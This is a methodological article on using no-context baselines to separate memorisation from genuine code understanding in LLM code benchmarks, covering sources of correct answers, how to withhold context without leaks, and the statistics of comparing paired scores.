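# No-context baselines for separating memorisation from code understanding in LLM benchmarks

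## What a no-context baseline is and what it can reveal

A no-context baseline is a control experiment for benchmarks that test how well large language models understand code. The experimenter gives a model the benchmark's questions but withholds the code they are about. If the model still scores well, it can evidently answer many of the questions without the code, so its ordinary score is weaker evidence of code understanding than it looks. Papers also call the test "closed-book", "direct-answer" or "w/o context".

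In *Code-QA-Bench*, for example, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) generated questions about ten well-known Python projects. One question concerns pytest, a popular tool for testing Python programs, which lets programmers attach clean-up functions, known as finalizers, to the resources a test uses. The question is what pytest does when finalizers fail, and how it combines the resulting exceptions (Python's error signals).

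Suppose first that the model has the repository, with tools to list, search and read its files. A search for "finalizer" leads to the method FixtureDef.finish() in fixtures.py, which contains most of the reference answer. The method runs every finalizer even if some fail, starting with the one added last. If several exceptions occur, it reverses their order and wraps them in a single BaseExceptionGroup.

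In a no-context baseline, the model gets only the question, without the repository. It might reply that pytest runs all the finalizers in reverse order and reports the failures as a group. Most of that is right, even though the model was given none of pytest's code.

An item of this kind has three parts. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *LongBench*, a benchmark for long texts, write them as an input I, a context C and an answer A. For a code benchmark, C is the code. The short part that stays when the code goes is the anchor input, a term from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LONGCODEU*; it may be a question, a description, a function name or the text of a bug report. In the with-context condition the model gets the anchor input and the code, either in the prompt or through tools. In the no-context condition it gets the anchor input alone. The items, the model and the scoring stay the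 same, and the difference between the two scores is the context gain:

Δ = (with-context score) − (no-context score)

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 528 questions like the pytest one. The models averaged 0.857 with the code (minus its comments and documentation) and 0.500 without it, so Δ was 0.357. An LLM judge (another language model acting as grader) scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and specificity and gave partial credit, so the 0.500 does not mean that the models got half the questions right.

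### Why public code invites the problem

Benchmark builders and model developers draw on the same public sources. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text that include code repositories, the bug reports ("issues") that users file against them, documentation, and answers on programming forums. For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues took projects, including Django and scikit-learn, from SWE-Bench, an earlier benchmark made from GitHub issues, and chose the topic of each question from a passage of the project's own documentation. A famous project's source code also appears outside its repository, in copies, tutorials and forum posts.

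Zhang and colleagues conclude from the closed-book scores that current models have memorised a good deal about these libraries. That is probably true, but the scores alone do not establish it, because memory is only one way to answer without the code.

### Four sources of a correct answer

The pytest item is useful here because different parts of its answer could come from different places.

**Item recall** is reproducing the answer to a particular benchmark item that the model saw in training. It requires contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in the training data. For pytest, the question and its reference answer would both have been somewhere in that data, and the model would repeat what it saw. One of the results in *Code-QA-Bench* shows that a model can do fairly well with no item recall at all. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions and reference answers, so they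 cannot have been in its own training data, yet it had the highest closed-book score of the four models, 0.560. (It may have had a different advantage, since the reference answers reflect its own idea of a good answer.)

**Repository knowledge** is what the model learned about a particular codebase in training, whether or not it saw the benchmark item itself. A model trained on pytest's source may know that FixtureDef.finish() exists and that it reverses the exceptions before wrapping them, a detail that is hard to work out without having seen the source.

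**General programming knowledge** lets a model infer an answer about code it has never seen. Clean-up routines usually run in last-in, first-out order, because later resources may depend on earlier ones. Python has had a standard type for bundling exceptions since 2022. A competent programmer who had never read pytest's code could work out much of the answer from these two facts.

**Guessing and cues in the item** need no knowledge of the subject. The pytest question asks how multiple exceptions are "combined", which reveals that pytest carries on after the first failure, the first point on the judge's marking list. A Django question in the same set asks why the programmers split a certain function into a public part and a private generator (a function that produces its results one at a time). The first point on its marking list is that the private part is a generator. On a multiple-choice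 item with four options, picking at random scores 25%. A lenient judge may also reward a vague answer. The floor is the score a model can reach by these means, with neither the code nor any memory of it.

Of the four sources, only item recall and repository knowledge are memorisation. A no-context score combines all four, so it cannot be used on its own to work out how much each contributed. The sources also overlap in places. A function name such as validate_email_format, an example from Zhang and colleagues, conveys the function's purpose, so a model that explains the function from its name is using both a cue and its general knowledge.

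These sources undermine a benchmark score in different ways. A score that comes from item recall measures only exposure to the test. A model's knowledge of a repository such as Django helps people who work on that repository, but it will not carry over to a company's private code. General programming knowledge is desirable in a model and becomes a problem only when a benchmark's users take the score as proof that the model read the code.

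### Four tasks and what understanding means in each

In *question answering*, the model gets a question in ordinary language and writes or picks an answer. *SWE-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about whole repositories, lists cross-file context, architectural understanding and dependency tracking among the task's demands. Understanding here means finding the code that answers the question and following it from file to file.

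*Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines code completion as continuing unfinished code by a word, a line or a block. A model that understands the project writes code that fits the names and functions defined elsewhere in it, but a model that doesn't may still write the line most programmers would write next, which is often correct.

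In summarisation tasks, the model writes a short description of a piece of code. A model that understands the code would base this description on what the code does, even if the function's name is misleading.

In clone detection, the model decides whether two pieces of code are duplicates. Copies with small edits are easy to spot. Semantic clones, which do the same job with different code, are harder to spot, and understanding them means recognising their shared behaviour.

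### Where the method comes from

The method predates today's language models and comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For the large SNLI dataset, paid online workers read premises and wrote a hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that the workers' writing habits revealed the labels. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Workers had tended to write contradictions by adding a "no" or "nobody", and entailed sentences by replacing a specific word like "dog" with a general one like "animal". Even "cat" was a sign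 of contradiction, probably because many premises described photographs of dogs.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same control on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which used both sentences, scored 80.6%. They also distinguished two ways a model might succeed without the premise, and this distinction applies to code too. The model may be using background knowledge about the world, which they thought might be defensible as part of understanding language, or statistical irregularities in the dataset, which they thought less acceptable.

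Reading comprehension came next. Here an item consists of a question, a passage and an answer, much like a question about a repository. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on five well-known datasets after destroying the information in one part: they either assigned questions at random or replaced the passage with gibberish that still contained the candidate answers. The results varied widely:

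| Dataset | Full item | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% |
| bAbI, task 18 | 93% | 91% |
| SQuAD (F1, a word-overlap score) | 79.1 | 4.0 |

The passage did not help at all in predicting the missing prepositions. On SQuAD, models did poorly without the passage, partly because they have to answer by marking a stretch of it, which is hardly possible when it is missing. Kaushik and Lipton asked for such baselines to be reported with every new dataset and in papers reporting improved models.

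The practice spread to later inference datasets such as *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which includes hypothesis-only results as a routine check. These results show why both the hypothesis-only score and the full model's score are needed. In the dataset's second round, a model given both sentences scored 43.3% and a hypothesis-only model scored 42.6%. Both scores were low, and further tests suggested that the gap was small because the items were too hard for the full model, rather than because the hypotheses leaked the answers.

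In these early studies, researchers trained a fresh classifier on the partial items, so its success mostly reflected patterns within the dataset, which belong to the floor as described above. A large language model gets no such training before a no-context run. The experimenter leaves the code out of the prompt, and the model relies on whatever it learned from the web. The test can therefore detect memorisation, which was hardly in question in 2018, but for the same reason its result is harder to interpret.

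The first *LongBench* tests for memorisation under the heading "Context Understanding or Memorization?" Bai and colleagues gave three models the questions from eight document question-answering sets without the documents. They did not run this control on the benchmark's two code completion tasks. On HotpotQA, whose questions are built from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 31.7 without context and 51.6 with it. On the English part of MultiFieldQA, for which the team had collected documents from many sources and commissioned new questions, the same model scored 15.7 without context and 52.3 with it. Bai and colleagues attributed the high no-context scores on the Wikipedia sets to most models having trained on Wikipedia. They proposed Δ, the gain in score from adding the context, as an indicator of how well a model understands long text.

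A Δ near zero does not show that a model answered from memory if much of the context never reached it. In their own results, Llama2-7B-chat-4k scored 25.5 on HotpotQA without the documents and 25.4 with them, a Δ of −0.1. But the HotpotQA documents average about 9,000 words, far more than the model's 4,000-token limit, and the experimenters cut the middle out of any text that was too long. ChatGLM2-6B-32k, which could take in the whole text, gained 28.1 points on the same questions.

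Later benchmarks, including *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) and *LONGCODEU* (Li and colleagues), applied the no-context run to code. The doubts about it also apply there, including the objection that a poor score on partial items does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

### When "no context" means something else

The term "no-context baseline" is not standard, so it is easy to go wrong when comparing numbers across papers. *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (Laneve, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) reports that chatbots misjudged whether programs were equivalent in about 41% of cases when they had no context and 29% when they had some. The 41% figure is not a no-context baseline, because every prompt contained all the code. The "contextless" prompt asked "Are the following functions semantically equivalent to the first one?" and then showed the functions. The "contextual"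 prompt added a few sentences of explanation, including the fact that the variants came from two standard compiler transformations. The 12-point difference therefore measures how much the explanation helped, not how well the chatbots could have answered without the code.

In their survey of 146 studies, Wang and colleagues use "context" in yet another sense, to mean whatever supplements the minimum a task requires, such as documentation or related files. For clone detection, that minimum is the pair of code snippets, so a detector "without context" in their sense still receives both snippets in full, whereas in a no-context baseline as defined here it would receive neither.

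## Deciding what to withhold and how to run the test

Deleting the code from a prompt rarely deletes everything the prompt discloses about the code. Anyone preparing a no-context run should therefore start with an inventory. Print one item exactly as the model would receive it in the with-context condition, system prompt included, and mark every piece of text that carries information about the code. The usual finds are:

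- the repository's name, which is enough to call up whatever the model learned about that project;
- file paths, which show how the project divides its work;
- identifiers, meaning the names of functions, classes and variables;
- error traces, which in Python list the files and functions leading to a failure and often print the failing lines themselves;
- code that a user pasted into a question or bug report;
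- answer options, one of which is a true statement about the code.

Tests also belong on the list of material to withhold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents make a long chain of changes to a project. It reports that leaving the tests for earlier changes in the repository raised success on the next change by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models that had clean runs both with and without those tests. The tests guarded against breaking old behaviour, but they also disclosed names and signatures that the next change relied on.

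Including the benchmark's name in the prompt can affect a model's score. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about images without showing them the images, and Gemini-3-Pro scored higher when the prompt named the dataset. The name can also be included without anyone noticing. In *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about 26 lesser-known repositories, the agents' prompt states the working directory, whose path contains the benchmark's name.

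### The withholding ladder

With the inventory done, the experimenter can decide how much of it to remove. The options can be ordered so that each includes one more kind of information than the last.

| Rung | What the model gets | What the step from the rung below measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier | The benchmark's name and the item's number | Nothing below it; a correct answer here suggests item recall |
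| 2. Anchor input | The question, description or issue text | Knowledge and cues that the wording brings into play, including item recall that needs the wording to surface |
| 3. Names | The anchor input plus file paths, function names or signatures | What names convey, through inference or by triggering memory |
| 4. Bare code | The code without comments or documentation | What the model gains from the bodies of the functions |
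| 5. Everything | The code with its documentation | What the documentation adds |

The no-context baseline is rung 2, and the with-context condition is rung 4 or 5. *Code-QA-Bench* tests rungs 2, 4 and 5. The context gain Δ therefore spans at least two steps, and part of it may come from names alone. Testing whether a model follows the logic of the code requires rung 3 as well.

A question about xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays, shows what each rung makes available. Zhang and colleagues ask about the role and structure of the function _normalize_path, and where the library uses it. The first three points on their marking list are that the function has three declared type signatures and one implementation, that it converts path objects to strings and expands local paths, and that it does not change remote addresses.

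At rung 1 the prompt would be little more than "*Code-QA-Bench*, xarray, question 12". A model that produced the three points from that would almost certainly have seen the item. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a model can memorise an item's text without its number. Some identifiers also contain more information than others. A SWE-Bench-style identifier such as pydata__xarray-4687 already includes the repository's name.

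At rung 2 the model receives the question. The function's name shows that it tidies file paths, and the leading underscore marks it as internal. A programmer who knows that xarray can open data over the internet might guess that the function leaves web addresses unchanged. The three signatures are much harder to guess.

At rung 3 the prompt adds the path xarray/backends/common.py and the signatures, so it now contains the first marking point. The score would rise even if the model inferred nothing, so it is worth comparing the reference answer with the prompt at every rung before running anything.

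At rung 4 the model can read how the function treats each kind of path and can search other files for calls to it. Zhang and colleagues produced this version by deleting docstrings (the descriptions that programmers write inside functions), comments, README files and documentation folders. They kept identifiers, imports, type annotations and text strings, so the "bare" code still contains many clues to what it does. Rung 5 restores the documentation.

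Scores may not rise evenly as a model gets more context. *PolyCodeEval* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, compares agents that build a repository from an empty workspace with agents that start from a skeleton of files and interfaces. The skeleton raised the full-pass and test scores but lowered the build score, because the new code had to fit a fixed structure.

### Items that stop making sense

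If an item says "explain the function above" and the function has been removed, the model has nothing to explain. A sensible model asks for the missing code and is graded zero. That score then looks like evidence that the model had not memorised the code, although the item could not test this. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by withholding code only in tasks that models could still attempt.

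Some items can be saved by rewording them in both conditions. For example, "the function above" becomes "the function _normalize_path in xarray". The new wording adds a cue, so the experimenter should record it as a move towards rung 3. The experimenter must remove items that can't be reworded from both conditions and count them. A pilot of twenty or thirty items, with a person reading every reply, will catch most of the problem items.

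Models sometimes answer a question even when information they need is missing. When Asadi and colleagues sent questions about images with no image attached, all the leading models they tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. A low refusal rate therefore does not prove that the items make sense.

### Wording and abstention

The prompt can leave the code out silently or announce that it is missing, and the choice affects the score. Asadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-5.1 using image questions. When they told the model that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for its best guess, accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they removed the image silently. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, silent removal gave higher accuracy in 23 subjects, lower accuracy in five and the same accuracy in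 two. They conclude that an announced control may underestimate how much models can answer without the image.

The added sentence both told the model that context was missing and invited it to guess, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The result may also carry over poorly to code, where a question about a named library reads naturally without attached context. Still, the silent version seems the better default, provided the prompt doesn't refer to "the repository below". Running the announced version on a sample of items shows whether the wording matters for a given model. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues print the prompt behind their no-code scores, so readers cannot tell which version they used. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tried instructing the model to ignore its inbuilt knowledge, which is a different manipulation because the result depends on how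 well the model can follow the instruction.

Allowing the model to answer "I don't know" also affects the score. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with four options each, abstains on 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right, for a score of 45%. If it had to answer all 100, it would get about ten more right by chance and score about 55%, with no change in its knowledge. Forced answers suit the main comparison because they don't depend on how readily a model abstains, but they need a guessing correction or a chance-level floor. A second run that permits abstention then shows which questions the model answers without being forced to. The abstention rule should be the same with and without the code, and the report should count abstentions, refusals and wrong answers separately.

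### Equal effort and repeated runs

An agent that is given the code usually also gets more opportunity to reason. Lyu and colleagues allowed their agents up to 25 turns to search and reason but gave the direct-answer baseline only one, so any gap between the two includes the benefit of extra reasoning as well as the benefit of the code. If the code fits into the prompt, experimenters can solve this by giving both conditions one turn and the same reasoning setting. Otherwise, they can at least give both the same allowance of reasoning tokens (the units in which models read and write text).

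It is sometimes impractical to use identical settings for runs with and without context. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because some image-free runs at high effort went into endless loops. They then compared the two effort levels on selected datasets and found no significant difference in accuracy.

Temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, should match too, and each item needs several runs. In *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, three runs of the baseline agent on the same 150 tasks solved 47.78% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.54 points, so a two-point gap between single runs would be weak evidence of a real difference. Lyu and colleagues had the judge score each answer three times, which averages out the judge's variation but not the model's. For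 the no-repository answers they used to pick hard questions, they also averaged over several independent runs.

### Making "no context" true

The safest no-context run is a call to the model in a fresh session, with no tools, files, web search or stored memory. It is easy to reuse a session by mistake, and if the with-context run came first, the code will still be in the conversation.

Some experimenters will want to keep the agent software the same in both conditions, and then there are many leaks to close. The rules in *MemDev-Bench* are a good guide to where they are, although its "closed-book" agents may read the current copy of the project, which a no-context agent may not. They forbid:

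- web search, web pages, and queries to other models;
- the project's version history, which contains earlier and sometimes later code;
- copies of the project in Python's installation folders, package caches or downloaded archives.

The software also switches off the agent's built-in persistent memory. In addition to a written prohibition, the set-up disables the search tools, and a separate program checks every remaining command before it runs. The agents can still reach the network to install packages. A no-context run needs no packages, so it can be fully offline.

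Installed copies of the code being tested are a particular risk. Most Python test environments include pytest and its source code, so an agent with a command line can look up the answer to a pytest question even when its workspace looks empty. Prepared environments can leak other information too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* audited its own environments and found the names of hidden tests in some of the system images.

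### Two control runs that set a floor

A no-context score of 0.50 is hard to judge without knowing what a model with no memory of the repository would get. Two extra runs can help estimate that.

One comparison puts the same questions, still without code, to a model whose training cutoff precedes the repository. This model cannot have memorised the code or the items, so its score is the floor plus whatever general programming knowledge adds. That helps isolate memory, because general knowledge is one of the things to subtract. But older models are usually weaker, and a newer model may infer more answers without having memorised anything. Giving both models questions about another repository, newer than either cutoff, shows how much of the difference between them is general ability.

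Asadi and colleagues applied a version of this control to a chest X-ray benchmark. They took a small text-only model released about nine months before the benchmark and trained it on the public questions with the images removed. It outscored the leading image models on the held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its success must have come largely from patterns in the questions. Because of the training, its score measures how well the answers can be predicted from patterns in the dataset, and is higher than the baseline score of a model without that training would be.

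For code, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* keeps the model the same and varies the date of the code. The model sees the first 40% of a code change and continues it, and its score on changes made to the same repositories after its cutoff serves as the floor. This avoids the problem of weaker models. But a model may know a repository's older code and imitate its conventions, so the floor includes some repository knowledge, and the comparison mainly isolates recall of particular changes. No code benchmark discussed here has used an older model as described above, so that version remains a proposal.

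The second run pairs each question with code from the wrong repository. A with-context prompt contains the right information, but it is also longer than a no-context prompt and full of code. Code from the wrong repository matches that length and format without supplying the information. If the agent has tools, it also gets the same number of turns as in the with-context run, which addresses the unequal effort described earlier.

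This too is only a proposal for code, but researchers in other fields have run similar tests. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tests whether models reproduce memorised text when given no context, a relevant document or an irrelevant one. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) includes conditions in which the examples come from a different game than the one being tested.

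A third related result shows that wrong context can lower accuracy. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) studies models that read several candidate solutions before answering a problem. When the solutions belonged to unrelated problems, accuracy fell 16.4 points below that of a model solving the problem afresh, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer from the irrelevant material. A wrong-repository score below the no-context score is therefore a sign of distraction, and the experimenter should not use it as the floor. Some models will also correctly point out that the function is not in the code supplied, and the experimenter should count those replies separately.

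The substitute should be in the same language as the code it replaces and of similar length, and it must not depend on that code. For example, code from seaborn would be a poor substitute for matplotlib code, because seaborn is a plotting library that calls matplotlib's functions throughout.

### A sample prompt pair

The following pair applies these choices to the xarray item. The no-context prompt is:

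> Answer this question about xarray, an open-source Python library. Be as specific as you can and use no more than 200 words. If you are unsure, give your best answer.
>
> Question: What does _normalize_path do in xarray's backends, and which parts of the library call it?

The with-context prompt has one added block:

> Answer this question about xarray, an open-source Python library. Be as specific as you can and use no more than 200 words. If you are unsure, give your best answer.
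>
> Source code: [the relevant files]
>
> Question: What does _normalize_path do in xarray's backends, and which parts of the library call it?

For the wrong-repository run, the block holds files from another project and everything else stays as it is. Most faults in the set-up leave traces in the replies or the logs:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The item depends on the missing code | Replies ask for the function or file |
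| The wording implies that code is present | Replies begin "In the code you provided" and describe invented code |
| Search or tools are still on | Replies contain links or facts from after the training cutoff; the log lists tool calls |
| The library is on the machine | The log shows reads from Python's installation folders |
| The session still holds the code | Long exact quotations and correct line numbers; scores close to the with-context run |
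| The prompt contains the answer | Correct details in the reply all appear in the prompt |
| The reasoning or length limit is too low | Empty replies, or replies that stop mid-sentence |
| Abstention rules differ | "I don't know" is common in one condition and absent in the other |

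## Scoring the gap between the two conditions

After both runs, every item has two scores, one with the code and one without it. Three simple measures help compare them. In the formulas, W is a model's with-context score, B is its no-context score and c is the expected score from random guessing, all as fractions of 1.

| Measure | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Context gain (Δ) | W − B | How much higher the model scores when it has the code |
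| Share of the remaining room | (W − B)/(1 − B) | How much of the score missing without the code comes back with it |
| Correction for guessing | (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is either score | What proportion of the answers the model knew |

The context gain is the easiest measure to explain, but a model that scores 0.90 without the code can gain at most 0.10. The second measure accounts for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. On the code questions in *LongBench v2*, Llama-3.1-8B went from 22% without the code to 32% with it, and GLM-4-Plus went from 38% to 46%. Their gains were 10 and 8 points, but each was about 13% of the largest gain possible. The second measure becomes erratic when B is close to 1, because it then depends on very few items.

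The correction for guessing assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or picks at random. If it can identify a fraction k of the answers, its expected score is p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the formula in the table. A score of 55% on four-option questions becomes (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40. The assumption is crude because it ignores partial knowledge. A model that can only rule out two wrong options on every question will score about 50%, which the formula converts to k ≈ 0.33, although the model can't identify any of the answers.

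Correcting both scores for guessing makes the context gain larger, because it divides the difference between them by 1 − c, where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. The correction doesn't change the gain as a share of the possible improvement over the no-context score.

### Why item-level results matter

All three measures use averages, which hide the items that changed. Take an invented benchmark of 200 questions with right-or-wrong marking:

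| | Right without code | Wrong without code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with code | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong with code | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

On 200 items, the model scores 75% with the code and 55% without it, a gain of 20 points. But the same averages could come from a model that gained 40 correct answers and lost none, or from one that gained 90 and lost 50. The second case would be worrying, because the model would have lost almost half of its correct answers when shown the code. Distinguishing these cases requires item-level results.

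Each cell can contain several kinds of item:

- **Right in both conditions (100).** The model didn't need the code for these. It may have remembered the answer, inferred it or guessed it. It may still have read the code properly when it had the chance, so these items don't prove that it ignored the code.
- **Right only with the code (50).** These are the best evidence of reading, but some will be lucky guesses. Others may be cued recall, memorised content that surfaces only when the model sees part of the original code.
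- **Right only without the code (10).** Some of these will also be lucky guesses. In others, a long prompt may have distracted the model, or the reference answer may describe a different version of the code from the one supplied.
- **Wrong in both (40).** These items may be too hard, or they may be faulty, with an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer.

Guessing alone can account for a fair number of items in the third group. Suppose the questions have four options and the model knows nothing about 64 of them in either condition. On average, it will get 4 of them right both times, 12 only with the code, 12 only without it and 36 neither time. Such guesses add equally to the gains and the losses, so they cancel out of Δ. If the model gets an item right only without the code in run after run, guessing is a less likely explanation, and someone should read the item.

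### Testing the gain

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the items whose result changed. If the code made no difference overall, a changed item would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In the invented example 60 items changed, so a split of about 30 to 30 would be expected, and the actual split was 50 to 10. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, gives the test in a form with a small correction for working with whole numbers. With g for the items gained and l for the items lost, it is:

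χ² = (|g − l| − 1)²/(g + l) = (|50 − 10| − 1)²/60 ≈ 25.4

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A value as high as 25.4 would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

The test shows that the gain is very unlikely to be zero, but the size of the gain is usually of more interest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from the difference on each question whenever two systems answer the same questions. For N items with right-or-wrong marking, the standard error of the gain is approximately:

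SE = √[((g + l)/N − Δ²)/N] = √[(0.30 − 0.04)/200] ≈ 0.036

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 13 to 27 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would widen it to 11 to 29 points. Pairing narrows the interval because some questions are easy or hard in both conditions, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared difficulty. For answers with partial credit, the analyst can use the same item-by-item differences and estimate the uncertainty by resampling the items, as Zhang and colleagues did.

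### A real example with 50 questions

Bai and colleagues ran the no-context control on five models for *LongBench v2*, which has 503 four-option questions, 50 of them about code repositories. The results are from 2024 and all five models have since been replaced by much stronger ones, but they still illustrate how little 50 questions can establish. The intervals below treat the two runs as separate samples because the published averages do not show which answers changed between runs.

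| Model | With code | Without code | Gain (points) | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 34% | 22 | 3 to 41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50% | 34% | 16 | −3 to 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 22% | 10 | −7 to 27 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 46% | 38% | 8 | −11 to 27 |
| GLM-4-9B | 28% | 34% | −6 | −24 to 12 |

Without the code, GPT-4o answered 17 of 50 questions correctly (34%). Random guessing would get 12 or 13 right on average, and 17 or more about one time in ten (one-sided p ≈ 0.10), so the score is not clearly above chance. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson's method for calculating intervals on small benchmarks, because the usual method makes them too narrow. In its simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of 22% to 48% for GPT-4o's no-context score.

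Chance may also be too low a threshold. The correct option is C for about 30% of the questions in *LongBench v2*, so a model that always chose C would score about 30% on the whole benchmark without knowing anything. The proportion may differ among the 50 code questions. A model with a true rate of 30% would get 17 or more of those 50 right almost a third of the time.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the models did relatively well on code without context because they had seen some of the repositories in training. That may be right. Four of the five scored at least 34%, which would be surprising if each had been guessing independently. But they all answered the same 50 questions, and a few questions where one option was obviously best would have raised all their scores. GLM-4-Plus's 19 correct answers would be significant on their own (p ≈ 0.03), but they are less significant as the best of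 five results.

The gains are just as uncertain. Only GPT-4o's interval excludes zero. GLM-4-9B got three fewer questions right with the code than without it, which is well within the noise. One reason to expect small gains is that at least half of the with-context runs were missing part of the code. Half of the code items are longer than 167,000 words, but the models could take in only about 128,000 tokens, so the experimenters cut the middle out of anything longer.

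GPT-4o got 11 more questions right with the code than without it. The published averages don't show how many answers changed in each direction, but item-level results would. If 11 answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, an exact version of McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.001. If 28 changed from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong, p is about 0.14.

A no-context score can also be suspiciously low. On the benchmark's 33 questions about tables and other structured data, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-Plus each scored 6.1% without context, which is two right answers when guessing would give about eight. Most likely, the models often declined to choose an option and the scoring counted this as wrong. Bai and colleagues also published a version of their main results that gives each invalid reply the 25% expected from guessing, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 41.0%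 to 44.4%. No-context scores need this adjustment even more, since declining makes more sense without the text.

### How many items are enough

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items a paired comparison needs. For right-or-wrong marking it can be written as:

N = 7.85 × (d − Δ²)/Δ²

Here d is the share of items whose result changes between conditions. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level. Rounded results for some plausible cases are:

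| True gain | 20% of items change | 30% change | 40% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 620 | 930 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 150 | 230 | 310 |
| 20 points | 30 | 50 | 70 |

These numbers are for detecting a gain. Testing whether a model remembers anything is often harder, and requires comparing the no-context score with the floor. With four options and the same 80% chance of success, a one-sided test needs about 150 questions to distinguish a true score of 34% from 25%, and about 480 to distinguish 30% from 25%. A benchmark of 200 items is therefore reasonable for finding large effects, but small effects need 500 or more.

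Repeated runs can partly make up for having too few questions. In a worked example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More runs eventually stop helping, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

All these figures assume that the items are independent, but questions about the same repository tend to be easy or hard together. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues from 12 repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The standard adjustment is to divide the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per repository and ρ is the correlation between items from the same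 repository. If Qiu's estimate of ρ = 0.037 is applied to *Code-QA-Bench*, its 528 questions about ten repositories would be equivalent to about 180 independent questions.

The loss could be greater for no-context scores, because a model probably remembers much more about some repositories than others. This loss matters when the conclusion is meant to apply to repositories outside the benchmark, and adding repositories will then usually help more than adding questions about the same ones. If there are very few repositories, the analyst can't fix the problem afterwards. When Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling whole repositories from a sample of two, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time instead of 95%.

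In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends the mid-p variant of McNemar's test for benchmarks with fewer than 100 items. This variant is a little less cautious than the version above. For the gain, Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's confidence interval, which adds one to both the gains and the losses before calculating. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the items, because they were too narrow in nearly all the simulations at this size.

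### Free-text answers

Free-text answers pose an extra problem because nobody knows in advance what an uninformed answer will score. The score depends on how many marks the LLM judge gives a fluent answer with little or no correct information.

Zhang and colleagues' judge gives up to five marks each for accuracy, completeness and specificity. Specificity means naming particular files, functions and classes. As the scale is worded, an answer that names plausible but wrong functions could get 5 for specificity and 0 for the other two, for an overall score of 0.33. The results suggest that answers did earn marks for sounding specific. On 100 questions drawn from the projects' documentation, the four models' average marks without the repository ranged from 3.54 to 4.05 for specificity, but only from 2.43 to 3.28 for accuracy.

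Leaving out specificity lowers the models' average score on these questions from 0.63 to 0.57 without context and from 0.86 to 0.80 with the code, so the context gain stays at 0.23. The specificity marks therefore make the models look as if they remember more, but have almost no effect on the gain. Reporting each axis separately lets readers check for this effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, *SWE-QA-Pro* also gives marks for clarity and relevance, which an answer can earn without containing any facts about the code.

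The experimenter can estimate the floor by having the judge score answers that contain no relevant knowledge. An easy way to get them is to shuffle the no-context answers among questions about the same repository, so that each answer is fluent and about the right project but addresses the wrong question. This estimate is probably too low, because the mismatch is easy to spot. The control run described earlier, on a repository newer than the model's training cutoff, gives a more realistic estimate. The measured floor can then replace c in the correction for guessing. If the judge gives partial credit, the result is a rescaled score, not an estimate of the proportion of questions the model answered without guessing.

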